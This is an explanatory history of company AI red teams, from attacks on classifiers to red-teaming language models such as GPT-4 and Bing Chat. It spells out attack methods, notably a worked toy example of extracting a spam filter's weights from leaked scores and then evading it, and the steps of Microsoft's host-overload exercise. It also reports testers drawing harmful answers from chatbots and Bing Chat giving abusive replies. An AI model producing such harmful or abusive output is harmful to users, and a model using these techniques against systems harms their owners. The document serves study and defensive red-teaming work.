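# How company AI red teams moved from attacking classifiers to testing generative models

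## What did company AI red teams do before 2022?

A company's AI red team attacks the company's own AI systems, as an adversary or a careless user would, to find failures before others do. A few large technology companies set up such teams between about 2018 and 2022. At first the teams worked on machine-learning systems that sorted, scored or predicted, such as image recognisers or the software that assigns cloud customers' jobs to machines. In 2022 and 2023 they turned to chat products and other generative models, which produce open-ended text, images or sound. The early teams took their name and practices from military war games and computer security, and most of their attacks from academic research on adversarial machine learning.

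### Red teams before AI

The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) draws on Micah Zenko's history to trace the practice to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon used simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to judge strategic decisions. Red stood for the Soviet Union, and in a typical exercise a blue team representing the United States defended against the red team. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of Google slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues, quotes a broader US military definition, which describes trained people with "an independent capability to continuously challenge plans, operations, concepts" and organisations.

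Computer-security staff adopted the term "red team" a few decades ago, as Ray writes in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a 2024 Microsoft feature. A security red team breaks into its employer's systems with permission. Fabian and Crisp write that Google's team imitates the motives and tools of particular opponents, from state-backed hacking groups to lone criminals and disloyal employees. Such an exercise tests the defenders as well as the software, because it shows whether anyone noticed the intrusion and how they reacted.

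Google's staff use "red teaming" only for an end-to-end simulated attack by an imagined adversary with a goal, and "adversarial testing" for single attacks on single parts of a system. Other companies and most journalists use the terms more loosely, which causes some of the disagreement over who had the first AI red team.

### Classifiers and the three classic attacks

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a mail filter marks each message as spam or not spam. A tester can usually tell at once when a classifier has failed, because there are few possible labels and one of them is correct.

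Research on attacking classifiers had settled on three main methods well before companies formed teams.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the output the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might add faint noise to a photograph of a dog so that the model labels it a cat, although any person still sees a dog. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

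Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the model misbehaves. For example, a spammer can get his advertisements past a spam filter by adding mislabelled messages to its training set.

Model theft, or extraction, means copying a model, either by taking its files or by training an imitation on its outputs. For example, a competitor could send thousands of pictures to a paid image recognition service and train its own model on the labels it gets back.

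Attackers can also chain these methods. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that attackers used theft as a step toward evasion. An attacker who has a copy of the model can test altered inputs on it unobserved, for as long as they like, before sending one to the real system.

### Which companies had a team, and since when

Microsoft said in August 2023 that it had established its AI Red Team in 2018. The team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, also dated it to 2018 in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, and described his group as the industry's first red team to focus on AI.

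Documents from the time support the 2018 date better than the claim that Microsoft's team was the first. In October 2020 Microsoft credited its routine security assessments of critical machine-learning systems to the "Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team" (Azure is its cloud business). Siva Kumar's own paper with Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, named Facebook as the first company in the industry to start an AI red team and described the practice as unexplored by others. Perhaps a Microsoft group did this work from 2018 and only later took the name "AI red team", which would reconcile the two statements, but that is an inference. A version of Ray's feature carried by the Brazilian trade association ABES gives the founding year as 2019, where Microsoft's own text has 2018.

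Facebook had an AI red team by October 2019, when Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues gave their affiliation as "AI Red Team, Facebook AI" in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*. The paper presents about 5,000 videos, some original and some altered with two face-manipulation algorithms, for a public contest in detecting deepfakes. The dataset was made to test other people's detectors rather than to attack a Facebook product. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that Facebook had the first AI red team, but it shows only that the team existed by 2019, and another company may have had one earlier.

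The start of Google's AI red team is harder to date. Fabian and Crisp say that the company created a dedicated team but don't say when. In 2023, ZDNET's *Hacking AI?* said the team was created "about a year and a half ago", which points to early 2022. But Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to “stress test” their* (2022) listed Google, Microsoft and Meta (Facebook's parent company) among the firms that had built versions of AI red teams since 2019.

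The two dates probably refer to different groups. Tech Brew described Google's ProFair (proactive algorithmic product fairness testing) programme, which was part of the company's Responsible Innovation team. Its staff considered a product's intended and unintended users, then designed tests around characteristics such as religion, gender or sexual orientation. For an image classifier, they checked whether it was equally accurate across skin tones. Sometimes they held live sessions where they tried to break the product together and shared leads. ProFair's tests did not require an attacker, and the programme hardly fit the definition of a red team that Google's security staff later published. But it deliberately tested for harm to ordinary users at a time when the security teams were looking for intruders.

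There is little evidence about AI red teams outside these three companies. Polyakov's 2021 conference slides, *AI Red Teaming*, list Bosch, the US Department of Defense, Facebook, Microsoft, MITRE, Nvidia and OpenAI as examples, without dates. Polyakov ran a company that sold such testing and listed it first, and he counted ordinary security researchers and outside consultants as kinds of AI red team. Google is not on the list, which is consistent with its team being founded in about 2022. Rodriguez, who later worked at Google DeepMind, separately says that he built and led the Defense Department's team while at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

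Tech Brew's article gives the fullest account of how Microsoft's team worked just before chat products arrived. A board of executives from across the company governed the team, and each project took one and a half to three months. One member might search the open-source software around a model for ordinary vulnerabilities while another tried to steal the model or reconstruct the private data behind it. Siva Kumar told Tech Brew that the team was also interested in the training data, the underlying software and the larger system around the model. Neither Microsoft nor Google would say what share of its products it red-teamed or how it chose them.

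Much of the remaining output was guidance for other people. By late 2020 Microsoft had published a taxonomy of machine-learning failures, advice on threat modelling and a scale, called a "bug bar", that incident responders could use to rank attacks on models. It had also held a public contest in evading classifiers.

### What other organisations feared

Siva Kumar and seven Microsoft colleagues also interviewed staff at 28 other organisations to learn what progress they had made in securing their models. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Cybersecurity firms were the largest group, with ten, followed by healthcare and government. At each organisation, the interviewers sought out the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who could be the same person in a small firm. They published the results at an IEEE security workshop in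 May 2020.

The interviewers read out a list of attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most. The six that drew any votes were these:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Corrupts the training data | 10 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model | 6 |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from the model's outputs | 4 |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off | 4 |
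| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | Alters an input to cause an error | 2 |

Each respondent had one vote, but the column adds up to 29, one more than the number of organisations. The error does not change the ranking. Poisoning came first, and the interviewers suspected this was partly because respondents remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended in 2016 after users taught it to produce offensive messages. A financial-technology firm mentioned Tay when it explained its worry about a corrupted recommendation system. Adversarial examples, though heavily researched, came last of the six, and their physical variant, such as an altered object in front of a camera, received no votes. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that the organisations they spoke to did not make cars or drones.

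The study's most quoted figure is the share of organisations that lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In the third version of the paper, from March 2021, this is 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the findings, which exclude three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Adding those three to the 22 produces the larger count. Both shares are just under nine in ten, which Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021) rounded to "almost 90%". Only three organisations said that they secured their systems at all. Five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

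Some of the others assumed that someone else was handling the problem. Many security analysts believed that popular programming libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted these attacks, and some customers of ready-made cloud models expected the provider to defend against them.

The sample was small, left out start-ups and leaned towards security-conscious organisations in the United States and Europe. A broader sample would probably have been even less prepared. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a 72-participant study by Boenisch and colleagues that also found low awareness among practitioners. The 2020 interviews also reflect how the field saw itself, because they covered only failures caused by malicious attackers and excluded models that misbehaved with innocent users.

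### A catalogue in the analysts' own format

Siva Kumar and colleagues proposed to remedy the ignorance they had found by extending ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks, to machine learning. Security analysts already shared this catalogue, which arranges the known behaviour of intruders by tactic (what the intruder is trying to achieve at a given stage) and technique (how they do it). Microsoft and MITRE released the result, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, in October 2020.

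The catalogue borrowed ATT&CK's format to suit its readers. In its announcement, Microsoft named security analysts as the primary audience and argued that they should not have to learn a new framework to understand a new kind of threat. ATT&CK had been public since 2015, and Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a survey by the University of California at Berkeley and the security firm McAfee in which more than 80% of companies used it. The format also suited the attacks. Microsoft had observed intruders combining adversarial machine learning with phishing and "lateral movement" (moving from one compromised machine to the next), and a single table could include all of these methods. The catalogue began with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had judged effective against systems in actual use, to keep it from becoming a list of laboratory results.

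MITRE lists eleven partners on the project besides itself and Microsoft, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and Airbus. The project's own page, Microsoft and MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2020), credits 43 people by name, of whom 21 worked at Microsoft and none are listed for Google or Facebook. The matrix was intended as an industry document, but it largely recorded one company's experience. MITRE later revised and renamed it.

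### The tabby cat problem

Security staff often doubted that attacks on machine learning were relevant to their work. Siva Kumar recalled in SC Media that in 2016, when researchers showed they could make an image recogniser mistake a panda for a gibbon, industry professionals did not think the principle applied to their own systems. In the 2020 interviews, one analyst said, "This [adversarial ML] looks futuristic." Hyrum Anderson, principal architect of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described the same reaction in a talk at a security conference in early 2021, reported by Dark Reading. By then, researchers had written more than 2,000 papers on techniques such as making a model classify two nearly identical pictures of a tabby cat differently. Security staff were dealing with phishing, ransomware and leaked passwords, and did not see how such examples related to those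 problems.

The teams answered with forecasts, incidents and demonstrations. Microsoft quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30% of all cyberattacks on AI through 2022 would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. The project page for the matrix gave the figure as 30% of cyberattacks, a much larger claim. Microsoft also pointed out that in 2020 a machine-learning component of a commercial product was entered for the first time in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Anderson had stronger evidence. He named the people who were already getting round spam filters and content moderation, and he described an exercise in which his colleagues had turned an internal Microsoft model against the cloud service that depended on it. The exercise caused a denial of service, which any security department would recognise as damage.

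The sceptics still had a point. In 2020 Microsoft reported a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over four years, but gave no figure. As late as 2023 Daniel Fabian, the head of Google's red teams, said in an interview reported by ZDNET that there was "not a huge amount of threat intel" about real adversaries targeting such systems.

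## How did a red team attack a classifier?

In early 2021, Hyrum Anderson described an exercise in which Microsoft staff used a model to attack the cloud service that depended on it. It is the best documented case of a company attacking its own machine learning before chat products arrived. Several accounts of the exercise disagree on one important point.

### Overloading a cloud host

The red team attacked an internal web portal where users requested computing resources. A model decided which physical machine, or host, would run each requested virtual machine or container (a program packaged so that it can share a host with others). When the model made an error, it placed a job on the wrong host. Cloud operators commonly promise their tenants more capacity than a host has, because most jobs use less than they ask for. This fails when too many jobs on one host need their full share at once.

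Dark Reading gave the fullest description, based on Anderson's talk. The team started with a working login for the portal, assuming a real attacker could get one by phishing or from an employee who reused a password. Once inside, they found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected it. They used these to train their own model. Anderson called it a "poor man's" version, probably not identical to the real one, but it let them work offline. They did not know how the live model was logged or monitored, so any experiment on it might have given them away.

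The red team used its copy of the classifier to find resource requests that were certain to oversubscribe a host. Then they logged in through a different account, submitted those requests and ran programs on the resulting virtual machines that used as much processor time and memory as possible. The other containers on the same host ran short of both, which denied service to their owners.

Accounts disagree about whether the team built a copy of the model. The *Case Studies Page*, a set of worked examples released with Microsoft and MITRE's 2020 threat matrix, reports that the team found the model file as well as the training data. If so, the team did not need to build an imitation, and the attack was white-box. Anderson's version is probably more reliable, since he worked in the group that ran the exercise and explained why a rough substitute was good enough. AVID (2023), a public database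 of AI vulnerabilities, mentions only that the team took data. The original case study gives no published source, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

AVID also credits the exercise to the "Microsoft AI Red Team", but the 2020 text names the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team. This fits the earlier guess that the present name came later.

MITRE's revised catalogue, ATLAS, divides the exercise into eight steps, which the website PromptRiskDB reproduces. The steps cover the version of the exercise in which the team had the model file.

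| Step | ATLAS tactic | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Gathered information about the model |
| 2 | Initial access | Entered the network with a valid account |
| 3 | Collection | Found the model file and training data |
| 4 | Exfiltration | Copied both out by conventional means |
| 5 | Attack staging | Made adversarial inputs offline |
| 6 | Model access | Reached the live model through an exposed programming interface |
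| 7 | Attack staging | Checked that the inputs worked on the live system |
| 8 | Impact | Replayed them and achieved the goal |

Any security red team would have known how to carry out the first four steps, which are ordinary intrusion, and how to call an exposed interface in step 6. Knowledge of machine learning mattered mainly in step 5, when the team had to work out which requests the model would handle badly. ATLAS classifies the result as evasion, although the team made the model allocate hardware badly rather than avoiding detection by it.

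In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) concluded that access control and permissions were still the most important protection for a machine-learning system. The exercise supports this conclusion, because the team could not have built their copy in the way he described if Microsoft had restricted access to the training data. He also recommended sanity checks on a model's decisions, such as a rule to stop it from committing more of a host's resources than the host could supply. Such a rule would block the attack without making the model itself harder to fool.

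### Altering an image until the model fails

The Azure Red Team's other published exercise was closer to the academic literature. Its target was a new Microsoft product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on equipment near where data is collected. The team didn't have to steal anything, because a version of the product's model was publicly available. They sent that version queries, studied its answers and built a program that kept altering an image, in ways people could not see, until the model misclassified it. The team then gave the altered image to the product, which made the same mistake.

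PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Edge AI Evasion* divides the exercise into five steps and stresses that the manipulation was automated and continuous. None of the published records gives the product's name, the number of images or the share of attempts that worked. The exercise shows that the team could automate such an attack, but not how vulnerable the product was.

A program like this can work in two ways. If the attacker has the model's internals, he can compute a gradient, which measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. He then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that helps him. If he sees only the answers, he can try small changes and keep those that bring the score closer to the one he wants. Both ways depend on a number that tells the attacker whether he is getting warmer. (Whether gradients are as useful against language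 models is a separate matter.)

MITRE's own AI red team ran a harder variant against a commercial face-identification service. As in the Azure exercise, the team started with a valid account and did most of its work on a substitute model. It used the account to find out which people the service could recognise, then trained the substitute on openly available data. On this model, the team designed a patch, a small patterned area that makes the system take one person for another. It optimised the patch over many simulated changes of view so that it would work on camera from more than one angle. The patch then caused the real service to make the specific misidentification the team had chosen.

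Some tests needed much less mathematics. Will Pearce, who led AI red teaming within Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described one in a 2021 company podcast, *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*. (Counterfit was a tool he had written to automate his attacks.) The target was a system that read expense receipts. An employee who had spent $20 could change the 2 to a 3 on the receipt and gain $10. Pearce said many such systems send a receipt to a person if the model's confidence is below a threshold, such as 90%, and otherwise accept the model's reading. The fraudster therefore has to make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

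### Copying a spam filter

Before Pearce joined Microsoft, he and Nick Landers carried out one of the clearest examples of model theft. They targeted an email protection system sold by the security firm Proofpoint. The system scored each message and left the scores in the email's headers, technical lines that most readers never see. Anyone who could send a message through the system and look at the result could read its scores.

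Pearce and Landers sent a large public collection of emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, through Proofpoint's email filter. They recorded the score for each email and trained their own model on these pairs to imitate the filter. From this copy, they learned which words raised or lowered a message's score. According to the *Case Studies Page*, they then used a program to find messages that did well on the copy, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-20634, probably the first machine-learning entry in the CVE list that Microsoft had pointed to.

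A much smaller filter makes the method easier to follow. Suppose that it knows five words and gives each a weight: prize +3, invoice +2, meeting −1.5, regards −1 and minutes −2. To the sum of the weights it adds a fixed starting value, or bias, of −1. It blocks any message whose total is above 0. An attacker knows the five words but none of the numbers, and the filter leaks its totals, as Proofpoint's did. He sends six messages:

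| Message | Leaked total | What the attacker works out |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | −1 | The bias is −1 |
| prize | 2 | 2 − (−1) = +3 |
| invoice | 1 | 1 − (−1) = +2 |
| meeting | −2.5 | −2.5 − (−1) = −1.5 |
| regards | −2 | −2 − (−1) = −1 |
| minutes | −3 | −3 − (−1) = −2 |

There were six unknown numbers, and six queries have revealed them all. The attacker now has a perfect copy, which completes the theft.

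He can then evade the filter by adding words that lower the score. He wants to send "prize invoice", which scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the filter would block it. In his copy, "meeting", "regards" and "minutes" together subtract 4.5. If he adds all three, the total falls to −0.5 and the message passes. He needs all three because even the strongest pair, "meeting" and "minutes", leaves a total of 0.5. A human reader still sees an offer of a prize and an invoice, with a few harmless office words attached.

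The attack is harder, but still possible, if the filter returns only "blocked" or "passed". The attacker can start with "prize", which scores 2 and gets blocked, and then try adding different harmless words to it, one per message. "Regards" lowers the score to 1 and "meeting" lowers it to 0.5, so the filter blocks both messages. "Minutes" lowers it to exactly 0, and the message passes, which tells him that "minutes" is the strongest of the three. He can't learn the actual weights this way, because a filter with every weight doubled would give the same verdicts, but he doesn't need them to send spam.

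A commercial filter has many thousands of features and may combine them in ways that simple subtraction cannot undo, so Pearce and Landers fitted a model to a large set of scored emails instead of solving for each word's effect. Their copy of the filter could be crude, like the Azure team's copy, as long as it correctly predicted which changes would help an email get past the filter.

Adding good features to a bad input has also worked on other kinds of detectors. The same set of case studies includes an attack by researchers at the firm Skylight on the malware detector of Cylance, a security company. The researchers turned on detailed logging to see how the product calculated its reputation scores, and discovered a second model whose favourable ratings overrode those of the main model. They then found a string of text, drawn from the features of harmless files, that they could append to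 malware to get it past the detector.

Copying a model can take a lot of queries, and sometimes it isn't worth the trouble. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analysed a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Each detector gave the probability that a page was phishing, and entrants had to push it below 0.1. Four teams succeeded on every page with every detector, so the one with the fewest queries won. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors first, but dropped the plan when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred queries. They used 320, while the fourth-placed team, which had probably automated its attack, needed 9,982.

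However, the query count was a poor measure of effort. The winners relied on their knowledge of web pages and submitted their last entry on day 42, the final day of the contest. A single competitor in third place had finished by day 12 with 608 queries. An attacker who pays nothing for queries would prefer the quicker route. A red team that reports only its query count leaves out the time and expertise the attack required, which may be what deters a criminal.

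### Facebook's filters

Facebook's team worked on content that hundreds of millions of people could upload, and its early attacks were simple. In 2018 the company held an internal contest, the "risk-a-thon", in which employees tried to make its automated filters fail. Tom Simonite described the results in Wired in 2020. One group found that mixing languages in a post could confuse the hate-speech filters. Laying a grid or a pattern of dots over a nude photograph could also hide the nudity from the software while leaving it obvious to people.

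Neither trick requires a copied model or a gradient, but both are evasion all the same.

The rest of Facebook's defences helped determine which attacks were worth testing. Apruzzese and colleagues, who included David Freeman of Meta, described the company's spam protection as a funnel of four layers. The first is meant to stop automated scripts. The second checks whether an account is genuine and obtained its permissions properly, and the third checks for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the nudity and hate-speech classifiers that academic researchers usually attack.

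An attack like the one on the toy filter would work poorly against this funnel, which gives the attacker no leaked total to work from. The first layer is partly there to stop rapid repeated queries. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught him, and Facebook may respond to the same post by removing it, banning the account, asking for proof that the user is human or waiting to see what happens next.

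The first three layers, however, are unlikely to stop a person who uploads one photograph with dots over it, because the account is real and its owner posts at a normal pace. Apruzzese and colleagues say that most violations reaching the fourth layer are small in scale and come from real users. The classifier is the main obstacle for these users, and the risk-a-thon's homemade tricks were a realistic test of it.

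The researchers found similar evidence from criminals when they examined a commercial phishing detector that judged web pages by their appearance. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common methods were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring logos (23) and cropping (20), and some phishers had left the name out (16). Many of these changes stop software from reading the text in an image, which phishers have tried to do for decades. The researchers could not prove how any given page was made, but they thought it unlikely that phishers had computed gradients to make such pages.

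This was awkward for teams that had borrowed their attacks from academic papers. The same authors reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images and only 20% on real machine-learning systems. An invisible change to an image shows that a model is fragile, but an attacker who can fool the model by blurring a logo has no reason to make one.

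### The deepfake contest

Facebook's largest published project from this period tested detectors for deepfakes, videos in which software has replaced one person's face with another's. Cristian Canton Ferrer, who signed the 2019 preview paper as part of the AI Red Team, later moved to responsible AI at Meta. According to his RSA Conference biography, *Cristian Canton*, the red team was concerned with weaknesses arising from the use or misuse of AI in connection with misinformation and election interference. This remit covered fake videos of politicians as well as flaws in Facebook's own models.

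The company made deepfake videos to attack classifiers that it invited the public to build. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) report in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that it recorded 3,426 paid actors, who all agreed to have their faces manipulated. Only 960 of them appear in the finished dataset because time and computing power were limited. Most of the fakes came from a method that trains one shared network to represent two people's faces and a separate network to redraw each face. Passing the shared network's representation of the first person to the network that draws the second produces the second person's face with the first person's expression. Each pair of people needed its own model, which took about a day of computing, and the company trained 6,683 of these models.

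Entrants received 119,154 ten-second training clips, of which 100,000 were deepfakes. They could check their progress on a public leaderboard based on 4,000 other clips. The final ranking used 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen, 5,000 of them deepfakes. Half of the 10,000 clips came from the internet and the rest from Facebook's own recordings.

Facebook also made the hidden clips deliberately harder by blurring some, changing their frame rate or adding noise. The organisers laid distractions such as moving dots, shapes or text over about 30% of the videos, much like the patterns over nude photographs. Two social-media effects, a dog mask and a crown of flowers, appeared only in the final test. The flower crown, which covers part of the forehead, caused the detectors more trouble than any other distraction. The dog mask was among the easier ones, although it hides the nose and mouth. The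 testers had to measure this because they could not have guessed it by looking at the videos.

The contest drew 2,114 participants and more than 35,000 models. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports a top accuracy of 82.56% on the public leaderboard. On the hidden clips, the winning model scored 65.18%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The winner had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the runner-up had ranked 37th. Many entrants had evidently tuned their detectors to the fakes they could practise on. Meta (2020) elsewhere calls the 65.18% "average precision", a different measure, but the figure is probably accuracy because the results post also reports that no entrant reached 70% accuracy.

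Even a better score might not have made a detector usable. Dolhansky and colleagues had explained in the preview paper that genuine videos vastly outnumber deepfakes on a social network, perhaps by ten million to one. A detector that wrongly flags a small share of genuine videos would therefore bury its few correct finds under false alarms. They proposed a "weighted precision" to allow for this:

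wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of deepfakes the detector correctly flags, and FP is the number of genuine videos it flags by mistake. The factor α is the ratio of genuine to fake videos on the platform divided by the same ratio in the dataset. The preview used an α of 100, far below a realistic value, because the dataset was too small to support a larger one.

One detector they tried caught only 8.4% of the deepfakes at a setting where its precision was 93%, meaning that 93 of every 100 videos it flagged were fake. Most academic tests at the time would have used the 93% figure. With the weighting, precision drops to 93 / (93 + 100 × 7), or about 12%.

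After the contest, Facebook had outside researchers from Oxford, Singapore and Munich attack the winning models to find their weaknesses before it released them. The researchers found ways to make the detectors miss fakes and flag genuine videos. This last stage was the closest to a conventional red-team exercise.

### A right answer to measure against

These exercises varied, but the testers nearly always knew the right answer before they began. Facebook had made many of the fake clips itself and knew which ones they were. The receipt was for $20, and the email was still malicious after the attacker padded it with polite words. The model in the Azure exercise didn't sort anything into categories, but there was still a definite answer to whether the host had enough capacity for its tenants.

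Because the correct answer was known, testers could measure the share of clips a detector got wrong or the number of queries an attack took, then repair the model and run the same test again. They could also automate attacks, since a program that altered an image thousands of times could check each attempt by comparing the model's label with the correct one. Microsoft published no error rates or query counts for its Azure and edge exercises, but a machine could check the result of each.

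The testers also had in mind someone who was deliberately trying to make the system fail: an intruder with a stolen password, a spammer, a dishonest employee or someone spreading a faked video. Facebook's filters came closest to an exception, since the people who post forbidden pictures are often ordinary users, but even an ordinary user who covers a nude photograph with dots is trying to get round the filter.

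In the same podcast, Pearce said that he had also worked on several language models and that it was possible to force them to produce racist or impolite text. He gave no figures for these tests. Unlike attacks on a classifier, they had no list of correct outputs to compare the results with, so somebody had to read the text and decide whether it was offensive.

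## What changed in 2022 and 2023?

In his May 2021 podcast interview, Will Pearce mentioned only in passing that he could force language models to write racist text. Two years later, company AI red teams regularly ran tests of that kind. Researchers at AI laboratories had been looking for harmful text in language models since before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which is usually given as the reason for the change. They already called this work red teaming, a name they took from security work, but they had not adopted the attacks on classifiers.

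### Testing language models for harmful text

A language model learns to continue a piece of text, and a chatbot is a language model set up to answer users. Its makers train it on huge amounts of writing, much of it from the internet, so it can reproduce insults and private details from that writing.

In February 2022, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described an automated search for such text. The work came from DeepMind, an AI laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company. The target was a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The search had four steps:

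1. A second language model, the "red" model, wrote test questions.
2. The chatbot answered them.
3. A classifier that had learned to recognise offensive language scored each answer.
4. The researchers looked for patterns in the answers with the highest scores.

The red model's questions drew tens of thousands of offensive answers from the chatbot. Some of the questions were harmless, so a polite user could have received the same abuse. The researchers also repeated individual questions with the names of different groups of people filled in. Some wordings drew offensive answers about many groups, while others rarely did. In longer conversations, the red model could provoke the chatbot without using offensive language itself.

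The researchers also looked for leaked contact details. A simple text search could find these without a classifier, because phone numbers and email addresses have predictable forms.

Company red teams had spent years trying to fool classifiers, but here the researchers used one to judge the model's answers, which a person had done in Pearce's tests. The classifier's mistakes therefore affected the results. If it missed an insult, the researchers were unlikely to examine that answer, and any harmless answer it flagged by mistake was counted as harmful.

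Anthropic, another AI company, paid crowdworkers to chat with language models and try to make them say something harmful. In late summer 2022, Ganguli and colleagues reported on about 40,000 of these attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The models had between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters. Some were plain language models, and others had one of several safety measures.

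The researchers thought reinforcement learning from human feedback was the most promising measure. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Among models with this training, larger ones were harder to attack, while size made little difference for the other models.

Ganguli and colleagues sorted attacks into themes by hand and released their data so that others could improve on the method. They found harms similar to those found by DeepMind's automated search, but left a systematic comparison for later. Crowdworkers are slower than a model that generates attacks and must be paid, but they can notice kinds of harm that no classifier has been trained to detect.

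### Where the researchers got the name

Neither study grew out of the security teams' work. The attackers did not steal a model, poison its training data or alter inputs in ways too small for a person to see. Ganguli and colleagues cited the automated method and a red-team exercise on DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as related work.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) follows an earlier publication in defining red teaming broadly, as a structured search for flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system", often by people who adopt an attacker's mindset. This is close to the old military meaning, and it covers conversations with a chatbot as well as attacks on a network. The earlier uses of red teaming on language models that the report lists include efforts to reduce harmful output, tests by outside experts and attacks by one language model on another, but not evasion of classifiers.

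The DeepMind and Anthropic researchers had put the term "red teaming" in the titles of their papers months before ChatGPT came out. The field as a whole may have been less familiar with the practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) estimates that few people in AI knew about it when ChatGPT came out unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity.

Google's security staff would have called most of this work adversarial testing, which Fabian and Crisp expected the engineers who build a product to do. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed recent cases in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and still saw significant questions about what "red teaming" meant and how the practice related to red teaming in cybersecurity.

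### OpenAI's outside experts

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, the language model it released the following March. These experts tested early versions of the model and later ones with some of the protections OpenAI was developing. There were about 50 of them, according to Shrivastava's (2023) Forbes article, *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI*.

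OpenAI hired Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya, as a tester a month before it launched ChatGPT. He tested GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4 for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. He got ChatGPT to list ways to kill a Nigerian, and OpenAI removed that answer before releasing the product to the public. Other testers asked an early version of GPT-4 to write a Facebook post recruiting for Al-Qaeda, help find unlicensed guns for sale and explain how to make dangerous chemicals at home.

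These tests required different knowledge from tests on classifiers. A chemist can judge whether a recipe would work, and someone who knows Kenya or Nigeria may recognise a slur that an American engineer would miss. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that the exercise did not evaluate all possible risks. Fifty testers could show that a failure was possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it.

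The results were also easier to explain to management. Pearce had complained in Microsoft's podcast that it was hard to show impact by making a model mistake a dog for a cat. Managers already understood why a chatbot should not list ways to kill people of one nationality.

### Microsoft tests Bing Chat

Microsoft received GPT-4 before ChatGPT was public, according to Siva Kumar's SC Media column. Responsible-AI experts, who look for harmful, biased or illegal output, first tested the base model, GPT-4 without a product around it, according to an August 2023 post by Microsoft's AI Red Team. Microsoft then developed Bing Chat, which combined the model with its search engine. Dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours looking for new risks in Bing Chat before it launched in February 2023.

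The testers examined the entire search experience, so they could find failures that a test of the model alone would miss, such as a search result that misleads the model. Microsoft wrote that the findings guided how it later measured the risks and built protections before launch.

The figures are vague, though they sound large. If 36 people shared 500 hours, for example, each spent about 14 hours on the test, or less than two working days. The hours might also exclude the ordinary security checks and the earlier test of GPT-4, which Microsoft mentioned separately. By comparison, a single AI red team project in 2022 took one and a half to three months.

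After the launch, Bing Chat gave some users abusive replies, and Microsoft soon limited how much users could chat with it. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* therefore found it odd that Microsoft presented the product as an example of extensive red teaming. It also mentioned reports that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too early. The abusive replies prove that serious failures remained, but the testers may not have missed them. Microsoft's post did not say what the testers had found, so they may have reported the problem and been overruled, or the protections may have been too weak.

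The limit on chats also suggests that the product's new feature was conversation, in which every earlier message can influence the next answer. An attack on a classifier usually consisted of one input and one output, but a test of a conversation that stops after a single question will miss failures that take longer to develop. By August, Microsoft's list of protections included limits on "conversational drift".

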